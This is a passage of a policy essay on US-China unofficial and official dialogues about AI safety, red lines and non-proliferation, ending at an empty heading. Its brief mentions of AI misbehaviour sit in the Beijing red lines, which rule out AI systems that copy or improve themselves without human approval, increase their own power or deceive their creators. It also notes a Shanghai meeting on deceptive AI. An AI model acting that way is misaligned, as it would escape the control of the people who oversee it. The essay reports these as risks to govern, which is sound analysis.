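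The statement from that meeting (IDAIS, 2023) called for governments to require developers to register advanced models, submit to outside audits and shut down unsafe systems immediately. It also called on governments and companies to spend more on safety research. With a register, a government would know who has a powerful model, which is information any non-proliferation scheme would need, but registration would not stop anyone from having one.

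The scientists went further in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS), they proposed red lines for AI development:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
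- The remaining two, as FAR.AI summarised them in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, rule out systems that deceive their creators or carry out cyberattacks.

The red line on weapons applies to all "actors", with no exception for governments. If China and the United States accepted it, neither could build a model that helps its own scientists design a pathogen weapon. Yao endorsed this mutual restraint when he signed the red lines in Beijing. FAR.AI's list of signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also includes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio. On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.ai.

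Red lines are of little use if nobody can tell when a developer crosses them. After the scientists met in Venice in September 2024, their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS) proposed that developers of frontier AI show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. An international body could later set standards and commit to ways to verify that each country was enforcing them. Countries that failed to comply might lose access to markets.

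The Venice proposal comes closest to an enforceable agreement of any that Chinese scientists have signed in these meetings. It divides the work sensibly, because national authorities would examine the companies and foreign inspectors would only need to check that the authorities were doing their job. But an inspector who suspected the Chinese or American authorities of protecting a national champion would still have to look inside the company's data centre, which would again risk exposing its secrets. The scientists presented verification as a later step and did not claim that the necessary tools existed.

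The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute helped host it, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay that maps the dialogues. Participants again called for international red lines and wanted them to be specific enough to verify.

### London and the word "proliferation"

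The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum, which now organises IDAIS, hosted it with the Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell among the signatories.

They first recommend that states treat "the proliferation of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities" as a shared danger and promise to work on preventing it. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full text in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The Chinese version translates "proliferation" as *kuosan*, the word used in the Chinese name of the NPT.

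The scientists predicted that within a year, non-state actors with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. To slow this down, they recommended that governments and developers jointly set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing before release, and the developer might have to delay its wide release. They wanted these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

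They also proposed checking the identity of people who use the most capable models, and giving trusted defenders early access so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Until better defences exist, only approved users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and data.

They did not call for a ban on open-weight models, but they thought delays were particularly important for them. They also recommended that developers remove the most dangerous biological information from training data, which might "meaningfully slow proliferation" but would not be enough in the long run. Two prominent Tsinghua scientists signed these proposals, which would restrict Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

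The London proposals would, in effect, deny dangerous AI models to non-state actors. The signatories gave the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate, but did not ask them to forgo dangerous models or ask other countries to give up frontier models. This is narrower than the Beijing red line on weapons, under which nobody should build a model that substantially helps with weapons of mass destruction. The scientists may not have changed their minds, since the London meeting was about misuse and they mentioned loss of control as a future risk. But London shows Chinese scientists' support for "non-proliferation" only in a limited sense, because a government could follow all of the recommendations and still keep a pathogen-design model.

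The London participants also asked for less verification than the Venice participants did. They proposed that each leading country build its own capacity to test models and that governments share information about threats. Their text does not provide for one country to check another's tests.

The English and Chinese versions define "non-state actors" differently. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese one covers people or groups acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks foreign targets under contract to a security ministry would therefore count as a non-state actor in the English version but not in the Chinese one. American prosecutors say that China uses hackers in roughly this position, so the difference would be serious in a treaty.

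It may be only a loose translation. Near the end, the English text gives the stakes as trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, a difference nobody would bother to negotiate. Still, the scientists had only three days, while Brookings and CISS spent years on this sort of problem.

### Other channels

Concordia AI has counted 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Any total is rough because it depends on whether one-off workshops count and how much of a dialogue must be about AI. In March 2026, for example, the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars met at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI, according to China Focus.

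In May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, a group that included Shanahan met Chinese counterparts in Thailand to discuss testing standards for military AI. DefenseScoop does not name the organisers. An unnamed former American official described an exercise from earlier meetings in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to hit another country's plane, killing the pilot. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe this explanation. They concluded that general principles were not enough, and that a country would need good records of its weapon tests to show that the strike was an accident.

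The same official recalled a Chinese participant who suggested, perhaps as a joke, that a 75% safety level would do. The Americans wanted to finish the testing standards in Thailand, including rules for investigating an accident and for keeping the weapon out of use until someone had fixed it. They planned to work next on how terrorists might use generative AI to make chemical or biological weapons. The Americans met Pentagon officials before the trip and were due to meet them again afterwards.

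A dialogue on the digital economy deals mainly with trade and technology. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. In the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the participants recommended that both countries promote red lines for AI at the UN, make their model-testing methods compatible, and agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. The last proposal would forbid one of the main kinds of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's deterrence strategy depends on.

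The group also wanted the two countries to allow more trade in advanced chips for uses unrelated to national security, which would spread AI hardware rather than limit it. The participants noted the international importance of Chinese open-weight models but recommended no restrictions on them. They also discussed the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security and does not match the American use of "AI security".

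AI companies have played a fairly small part. One of the scientists who signed the Venice statement worked at Anthropic, according to FAR.AI's list. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the second edition of a document on research priorities, lists employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic alongside Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The first edition had 88 signatories from 11 countries. The document is a good way for company researchers and state-linked Chinese experts to exchange ideas, but a shared research agenda does not commit anyone to withhold a model.

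The National Committee's group proposed a high-level dialogue between leading AI laboratories and safety experts on loss of control over AI, protected from changes in relations between the two countries. This would be more useful for non-proliferation because companies know things that think tanks don't, such as how a model behaved in tests before its release, though they also have the most to hide.

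### What people can safely tell each other

A dialogue meant to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading can also spread it. In its 2024 brief, IAPS distinguished two ways this could happen. A participant might explain how to build a more capable system or reveal how capable a country's systems already are.

Safety research makes the first kind of leak hard to avoid, because many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. IAPS gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method helps to stop a model from giving harmful answers, and it also produces a better assistant. An American who taught it to a Chinese laboratory for the sake of safety would have helped a competitor. (Chinese laboratories have known this particular method for years, so the danger lies in whatever the leading companies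 have not published yet.)

People can reveal capabilities without meaning to. If the American team suddenly wants to spend a whole day on biological weapons, the Chinese team might infer, rightly or wrongly, that an American laboratory has seen something alarming. News that a company has started testing for a particular danger could suggest that its models are close to posing it.

IAPS is less sure whether such leaks would speed up an AI race. In one mathematical model it cites, knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In a later model, this is true only when a small lead gives a developer a much better chance of winning. IAPS therefore considers ordinary national security the better reason to worry about leaks.

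For each subject, IAPS separates what experts can discuss fairly safely from what they should avoid or handle with care.

| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety practices | Lessons from audits and from testing before release | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data |
| National regulation | Whether one regulator or several should oversee AI | Dangerous abilities of unreleased models |
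| International rules | Red lines and new institutions | Private evidence about which abilities will come next |
| Non-proliferation | Norms for publishing research, bodies like the nuclear inspectorate | How a company protects its model weights |
| Safety research | Keeping AI systems safe when they interact, detecting unusual behaviour | Methods that also make models more capable |

IAPS includes non-proliferation among the subjects it recommends, so fear of leaks is not a good reason to keep it off the agenda. The difficulty comes when the talks turn to details. Experts can safely discuss whether there should be an inspectorate, but to design one they would have to discuss how companies guard their model weights and how someone might get around those safeguards. IAPS admits that several of the safer discussions would be more productive if participants could use private information.

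Some participants worry less about this. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but didn't mind, because the Americans wanted to get their views across and Chinese intelligence would deliver them faster. That reasoning makes sense for opinions about testing standards, but much less for information about how a laboratory protects its model weights.

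### Who gets into the room

The talks are confidential, so outsiders depend on what participants choose to report afterwards. Brookings says both teams deliberately worked discreetly. Shanahan and the former official asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until after the Thailand meeting. The published results are mostly points of agreement, because people writing a consensus document leave out what they can't agree on. Nobody outside the London meeting knows whether anyone there proposed a ban on the most dangerous open-weight models, or whether a Chinese or American scientist rejected it.

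Governments influence who attends by granting or refusing visas. The National Committee's participants wanted the US government to make it easier for Chinese researchers in AI and semiconductors to get visas for conferences, and to avoid unjustified refusals. Meeting in Munich or Bangkok avoids the American visa system, but it costs more and takes longer, which favours senior people at well-funded institutions.

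That money comes from a small group of donors. The Berggruen Institute helps pay for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and was a partner in the IDAIS meeting in Venice, as FAR.AI reports in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. China Focus adds that American funding for such work comes mainly from foundations that already care about AI safety, while the research that shapes policy in Washington has other backers. Private money has probably helped the dialogues survive changes of government. It also makes the organisers likely to invite people who take the risks seriously, so agreement among the participants is weak evidence of how common their views are in either country.

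### Whether non-proliferation has been on the agenda

The unofficial dialogues have addressed non-proliferation in the narrow sense of keeping dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors. The IDAIS scientists' London statement focused mainly on the spread of cyber and biological capabilities to such actors. CISS and Brookings discussed misuse by non-state actors in Munich in February 2026, and the group that met in Thailand planned to work on terrorists' use of AI. Edelman also said that Chinese experts were among those who had told his side they worry about "rogue actors" and biological weapons.

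Mutual restraint has come up mainly among scientists. They proposed it in the Beijing red lines and added verification in the Venice statement, but they don't call it non-proliferation in either text. The policy experts have published nothing as demanding, although the National Committee's group endorsed work on red lines in general.

None of these groups has published an agenda item or recommendation for a have/have-not regime. In 2024, IAPS suggested a closely related topic, keeping dangerous AI from third countries. Someone may have raised it in a closed session since then, but no Chinese participant in these dialogues has publicly endorsed it.

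## How much unofficial talks reveal about government policy, and change it

If a Chinese scholar tells an American colleague over dinner that Beijing would probably negotiate an agreement to stop dangerous AI from spreading, the American learns something about the scholar. Whether he also learns anything about Beijing depends on how likely a scholar from a country with no interest in an agreement would be to say the same thing.

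An American who hosts unofficial talks is fairly likely to hear Chinese guests express interest in his proposals, even if their government has none. Organisers invite people who want to talk, and Chinese experts who think talks with Americans are pointless mostly don't attend. Guests who return for several rounds get to know their hosts, and few enjoy telling a friend that his main idea won't work.

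Participants in track-two talks may also have different concerns from government officials. A participant in some of these exchanges writes in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that Chinese policymakers and companies think mainly about American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Western hosts like to invite scientists such as Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, who worry about human extinction. Anyone who mostly meets scientists will overestimate how much officials share their fears.

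An expert's ties to government make their remarks harder to interpret. DefenseScoop (2024) described the experts who met in Thailand as influential people with close ties to their governments. Someone who advises a ministry knows more about official thinking than an independent scientist does, but is less free to repeat it. They might also be testing an idea at the ministry's request. The listener usually can't tell whether the speaker is passing on knowledge, following instructions or expressing a personal hope.

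Even well-connected observers hear contradictory accounts of what Chinese officials think. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that contacts who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy described its reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model differently. Some said officials saw it as one more cyber problem, while others said officials were shaken. In September 2025, Sheehan had asked people involved in China's AI Safety Governance Framework why the new version paid more attention to frontier risks. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. If Beijing is still undecided, nobody in Munich can reveal whether it would negotiate.

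Chinese participants in the 2025 talks would have misjudged the US government's view of AI safety if they had relied on the American experts they met. Those experts were still discussing catastrophic risks while JD Vance and other senior officials "openly mocked AI safety", according to Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in Biden's National Security Council. The administration began to take the subject seriously in the spring of 2026, a change Gewirtz attributes to Mythos.

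### CnAISDA and the agencies that would negotiate

A statement from CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, might seem more reliable than a private remark, since the association's main function is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues reprint part of a document it presented at its Paris launch in February 2025, which calls for the ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Few Chinese bodies with government backing have come so close to endorsing AI non-proliferation by name.

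The Chinese text is less suggestive of arms control than the English. Where the English has "proliferation", it uses *fenfa* ("distribution") rather than *kuosan*, the arms control term. The document also calls for countries to keep terrorists, extremists and criminal groups from using AI illegally, but the published excerpt contains no request for any state to give up a model. States could comply with it by denying AI to non-state groups alone.

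Singer and colleagues could not establish which government department supported CnAISDA. In June 2025 they found no sign of dedicated staff, a research team or a budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. A CnAISDA statement therefore shows what Beijing is content for foreigners to hear, which reveals more than a private remark but much less than a negotiating position.

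The officials who would negotiate work elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, a June 2026 Asia Society brief, maps the agencies on both sides and finds an "expertise-authority gap" in each country, where the people who know how to test frontier models have little power over them and those with power often cannot do the testing. The table is a simplified version of the brief's map.

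| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutes |
| Clearing models for public release | No agency with general authority | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Security and intelligence | National Security Agency and the civilian cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the PLA |
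| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Talking to the other government | Treasury, with the State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Ministry of Commerce on trade |
| Final decision | The president | Xi Jinping, with advice from leaders such as Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang |

Most Chinese participants in the unofficial talks work at universities or at institutes like those in the top row. To keep dangerous models from non-state actors, China would have to involve at least the Cyberspace Administration, which registers AI services before the public can use them. A halt in frontier training would also affect the military and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the country's computing infrastructure. A scientist at Tsinghua may not know what any of these bodies would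 accept.

The Foreign Ministry doesn't have the rank to direct these agencies either. It also lacks technical staff and depends heavily on outside experts, including those at a Tsinghua institute whose founding dean is Xue Lan and whose honorary dean is Fu. Asia Society concludes that CnAISDA's leading figures have no formal negotiating authority but are the most likely source of expertise and trust for an official channel. The brief suggests watching whether Beijing puts Yi Zeng on its delegation, which would be better evidence of government policy than his conference remarks.

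American expertise is no more secure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.

### How far one remark should move an estimate

An example with invented numbers shows why the remark in Munich is weak evidence. Suppose the American initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Beijing would negotiate. He thinks he would hear a favourable remark 80% of the time if Beijing would negotiate, and still hear one 50% of the time if it wouldn't, because of courtesy and the way organisers choose their guests.

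In 1,000 such dinners, there would be 100 cases where Beijing would negotiate, and he would hear the remark in 80 of them. He would also hear it in 450 of the 900 cases where Beijing would not negotiate. Beijing would therefore negotiate in only 80 of the 530 cases where he hears the remark, so hearing it raises his estimate from 10% to about 15%.

The same method works for other signals. The last column of this table again starts from 10%, and every figure is invented.

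| What happens | Chance if Beijing would negotiate | Chance if it would not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable private remark | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| No favourable remark | 20% | 50% | 4% |
| A security official offers limits if Washington accepts the same ones | 30% | 2% | 63% |
| No such offer | 70% | 98% | 7% |

The official's offer would greatly raise the estimated chance that China is open to an agreement, because a government with no interest in one would almost never make it. The offer would probably not come in any case, so its absence lowers the estimate only slightly. This partly defends people who think China is open to an agreement, since they can reasonably say that Beijing's failure to make an offer so far proves little.

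The American also learns more from a cool reply than from a warm one, because a cool reply cuts his estimate by more than half. The Chinese adviser who told Mark Beall that nuclear coordination "did not end well for the Soviet Union" was less polite than the setting encouraged, so his remark deserves some extra weight.

Visitors are most likely to go wrong when they hear the same remark from several people. If five people make the favourable remark and the American treats them as independent witnesses, his estimate rises from 10% to about 54%. But if all five belong to the same circle at Tsinghua and have discussed the subject for years, the other four may add almost nothing, and his estimate should stay near 15%. Most visitors to China are somewhere between these two cases, because the same few institutions arrange so many of the meetings.

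"Non-proliferation" has several meanings, so the same remark in unofficial talks could noticeably change an estimate of China's openness to talks on keeping AI from non-state actors, but barely change the estimate for talks on mutual restraint.

A listener who wants stronger evidence might ask what China would give up, or ask the scholar to consult a named agency and bring its answer to the next round. An agency that replies has at least considered the question. Statements made in Chinese to officials at home also deserve more weight than those made in English to foreigners, and a rule that costs Chinese companies money deserves more weight than either kind of statement.

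### What thirteen people thought was feasible

The estimate also depends heavily on the listener's initial estimate. Someone who began at 40% instead of 10% would move to about 52% after the same remark, so he and the pessimist would end up further apart than before. Jay Kimmel's poll suggests that experienced people start with very different estimates.

Kimmel asked the seven former US officials and six people from track-two work or AI safety to score each of the twelve subjects from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks can fail. Value meant the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

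Both groups thought cooperation on these subjects would be valuable, and the track-two group considered it more urgent. The former officials rated the feasibility of cooperation above 50% on only two subjects, while the track-two group was more hopeful about nearly every subject.

Kimmel then combined feasibility and value. Four subjects came out ahead:

- moderating the risk that current or near-future models help people to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
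- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

The first three are close to non-state denial. Kimmel thinks they did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. He considers a treaty unlikely in the near term.

The groups are so small that one respondent can change the result. If one former official had given a subject 5 instead of 2, his group's average would have risen by 0.4 points, and the same change in the smaller group would have raised its average by 0.5. The track-two group's lead on nearly all twelve subjects is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one optimistic person raises all twelve averages. Since people answered on a five-point scale, "50%" presumably means the middle of the scale, not a 50% chance that talks will succeed.

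Kimmel recruited respondents through his own contacts, and a different group might have given different opinions. The poll also measures what respondents expect of the two governments, which is only indirect evidence about the Chinese government.

It does show that some people who have dealt directly with Chinese negotiators expect little from talks on most of these subjects, even though they think the subjects are important, so indifference to AI risk doesn't explain their pessimism. It also gives some reason to discount track-two participants' optimism, since people who expect talks to fail have less reason to spend years organising them. But failed talks may also have made the former officials too pessimistic.

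### How talk could become policy

If Chinese officials haven't yet decided on a policy for frontier AI, unofficial talks can't reveal one but might help shape it. Participants can do this most directly by reporting to their governments. Edelman, of the American team, told Brookings that people in government don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and depend on outsiders for creative ideas. He did not think track two could ever claim better access than official talks. Such reports may have more influence in Beijing than in Washington because the Chinese Foreign Ministry relies on outside experts, but outsiders rarely find out whether a ministry used a report.

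Participants can also take their ideas into government jobs. In the AI dialogues, most of the known moves have been from government into the dialogues, as with Edelman, Ryan Hass and Fu Ying. They know what officials are likely to accept, which probably keeps the discussions realistic, but they would have to return to office to put the ideas into practice. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, went on to run the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, so his experience may have influenced companies more than governments.

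Better information about the other side could change policy even without an agreement. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and* (2025), Meserole recalled that the two teams exchanged memos early on about how military AI can fail. He reasoned that if each side believes the other doesn't understand the dangers, each has an incentive to cut corners to keep up. The memos showed that experts on both sides understood them. This is a sensible use of track two, though Meserole gave no example of a weapons programme that slowed as a result.

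Ideas from unofficial talks can also shape domestic institutions, as Singer and colleagues think happened with CnAISDA. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responding to Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher, welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. CnAISDA appeared eight months later. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed a domestic version of the safety commitments AI developers had made at a summit in Seoul.

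Party leaders had their own reasons, however. In July 2024 they called for a system to supervise AI safety, and they wanted a place among the safety institutes other countries were founding. The commitments have not changed company practice much either, if only half of the leading Chinese developers published any safety results in the past year.

More recently, Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Xiao Qian, Singer and Sheehan had all recommended something similar. But Mythos had given both governments a reason to want such an exchange, so the resemblance is weak evidence that officials took the idea from the experts.

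### Who prepared the 2024 nuclear statement?

The dialogue's best-known claim to success is the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), national security adviser Jake Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had already agreed on the same principle and had published their agreement by April 2024.

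Colin Kahl, who led the American team, told the Brookings webinar that he was proud the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the experts agreed, without quite saying that the dialogue caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, did credit it, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

Forrest's explanation doesn't fit the dates. The American experts published their glossary in August 2024, but the two governments must have started negotiating the joint statement by the autumn of 2023, because Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that it took more than a year. Sullivan had already said publicly in June 2023 that he wanted a global accord to keep AI from authorising nuclear use without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into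 arms control talks*. By May 2024 American officials were openly urging Beijing to make the pledge, as Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reported.

Kahl's more modest suggestion is harder to test. In October 2022, when Kahl was running its policy office, the US Defense Department had promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop". The American experts may therefore have brought the principle from the government into the dialogue, rather than the reverse.

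Sullivan says Beijing hesitated because it distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and a deal would expose a difference between China and Russia. Chinese experts in the dialogue had discussed the principle for years and could have assured officials that it was harmless, but a reassuring report from Tsinghua would not have removed either concern. Gewirtz remembers American officials pressing the subject until Beijing saw that it had little to lose and that the world expected the United States and China to lead.

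AI Safety in China instead credits the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan says the meeting produced no significant results, although it helped both sides identify risks that needed more work.

All these witnesses have something to gain from their version. Kahl and Forrest want people to value the dialogue, while Sullivan and Gewirtz were defending their own diplomacy. Sullivan's account fits the dates best, and most likely the governments negotiated the statement and the experts made it a little easier to accept. A Chinese official's account of why Beijing agreed would be better evidence than any of these.

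The dialogue did better as a forecast of Beijing's position. Readers could learn in April 2024 that the Chinese experts accepted human control, and Beijing accepted it too within seven months.

### The report that changed nothing

An earlier agreement among experts would also have misled a reader who took it as a guide to government policy. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint report on cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces.

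Suppose that during a crisis, American hackers break into a Chinese satellite network to read messages between ordinary army units, but the network also carries nuclear orders. Chinese officers discover the intrusion and can't tell whether the hackers came to listen or to cut the link before a strike, so they move their missiles to safety. American satellites detect the movement, and American officials wonder whether China is about to attack.

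Track-two participants asked both governments to pay attention to this risk, but Jiang (2025) writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that their points "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes". Jiang Tianjiao, the Fudan researcher, has taken part in several such dialogues on strategic stability, so he has little reason to play down their influence. His judgement covers only what the governments did together, and either might have quietly changed its own rules for hackers. He still wants the two countries to explore promises not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems.

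The failure is better explained by how much the two governments would have had to give up than by bad relations, since relations were also poor when they negotiated the 2024 statement. Neither country had plans to let a machine decide on nuclear war, so they gave up nothing by making that promise. Leaving nuclear networks alone would mean giving up access that intelligence agencies work hard to get and might want in a war. Jiang describes Chinese concern about American plans to disable enemy missiles before launch, partly by cyberattack.

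Compliance would also have been difficult to check. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai institutes told the Brookings webinar that governments accuse each other of breaking cyber norms because nobody has the technology to verify behaviour. Experts can agree that a danger exists and still have no way to verify compliance. An agreement to halt frontier AI would resemble the cyber case in both respects. Denying AI to non-state actors looks more like the nuclear statement, at least until it requires a government to block publication of a popular model.

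### Scientists and the bomb

Two cases are limited evidence, but scientists have been trying to influence nuclear policy through unofficial talks since the 1950s. The Pugwash Conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists, including Americans, Soviets and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan, met in a village in Nova Scotia. They attended as individuals, but many had access to their governments. Jerome Wiesner went to the Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

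At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. Ideas from unofficial meetings rarely appear in a leader's offer so soon. But the two governments couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it didn't need the stations.

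The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes a more ambitious claim in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), that contacts between American and Soviet scientists helped to change Soviet policy on missile defence. From 1964 the Americans argued at Pugwash conferences that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical at first, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin was still defending the idea of missile defence. In 1972 Moscow agreed to strict limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

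Moscow also had other reasons to want limits on both countries' systems. Its own was expensive and giving Soviet engineers trouble, and the Americans had decided to build one. The scientists may have supplied an argument for something Soviet leaders were coming to want anyway. Evangelista makes a broader point about the Soviet Union that is relevant to China. Because the state was so centralised, outsiders found it hard to reach its leaders, but few institutions could block an idea that did reach them.

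Chinese scientists stayed away from Pugwash from about 1960 until the mid-1980s. In 1988 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences began regular talks with a Chinese group that included nuclear weapons scientists. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories also worked together on verification and securing nuclear material. The Academy committee and the Chinese group later produced a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms, so the AI experts were following an established practice.

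During these years China built up its own community of arms control experts, and in 1996 it stopped testing and signed the test ban treaty. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard finds that the treaty limited China's ability to modernise its warheads and that Beijing got no obvious reward for signing. He thinks China signed mainly to protect its reputation, because it did not want other countries to blame it for wrecking the treaty. A less generous explanation is that China had just finished the tests it needed most. Under either explanation, contact with foreign scientists probably gave China people who understood the treaty, but did not determine whether China signed it.

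Some of the Chinese participants in the nuclear exchanges had designed the weapons under discussion, an advantage that the AI dialogues mostly lack. They knew what China would give up under a test ban and could explain it to their own leaders. The nearest equivalent today would be engineers from DeepSeek or Alibaba, together with someone from the agency that clears their models for release. American security officials would probably object, as their predecessors did to the nuclear exchanges. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing nuclear weapon designs, which Beijing denied, and the exchanges between the laboratories ended.

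## What China has agreed to in official talks

If Chinese experts' openness in unofficial talks reflects government policy, some of it should show up in what Chinese officials agree to when they meet Americans. The two governments have held only two known rounds of official talks on AI, in May 2024 and September 2026, though their presidents have also discussed it at several summits. Each government usually describes a meeting in its own words, so one side sometimes reports an agreement that the other never mentions.

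### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva the following May. Singer and McGuire both say that American technical experts met Chinese foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Singer says the Americans had come for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks.

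Singer adds that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" trade in 2024, meaning looser controls on advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. He doesn't say who raised the idea or what the measures would have been. If Chinese officials raised it, they were at least willing to discuss commitments in return for looser chip controls, which would count against the claim that Beijing refuses limits on principle.

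China's Foreign Ministry described the Chinese team differently, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). It said Yang Tao, who headed the ministry's department for North America, led a delegation that included officials from the science and industry ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Cyberspace Administration. So several of the agencies that would have to carry out an agreement were represented, even if none of the delegates had a job testing models. The American chairs, Seth Center and Tarun Chhabra, were national security officials, not laboratory scientists.

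The ministry also wrote that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and that it had taken a "firm stance" against American "restrictions and suppression". In both accounts, China complained about American restrictions, but the accounts differ on how much of the meeting this took up. Singer's version probably comes from the American side. The White House said in a brief statement that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by" China. The ministry did not mention these concerns or terrorists in its account. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

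### The 2024 nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary includes the same point. This seems to be the only specific limit on the use of AI that both governments have put in writing after a meeting.

The two leaders' statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is narrow. If an AI system concluded from satellite data that missiles were coming and recommended a counterattack, a president who had six minutes to decide and approved it would still comply with the statement, even if all his information came from the system. The leaders did not define human control or say how either country could check the other's compliance. They also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner",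 but left each government to judge whether it was doing so.

The statement does not address who may own a dangerous model. The White House account also notes that the two countries had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI that year, which is more relevant to non-proliferation. China's resolution was about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and the American one also called for closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Neither deals with military AI or calls on anyone to hand over a dangerous model. But both governments formally supported the spread of civilian AI in 2024, and either would have to explain why if it now asked Indonesia to forgo the most advanced systems.

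### May 2026: an agreement to talk

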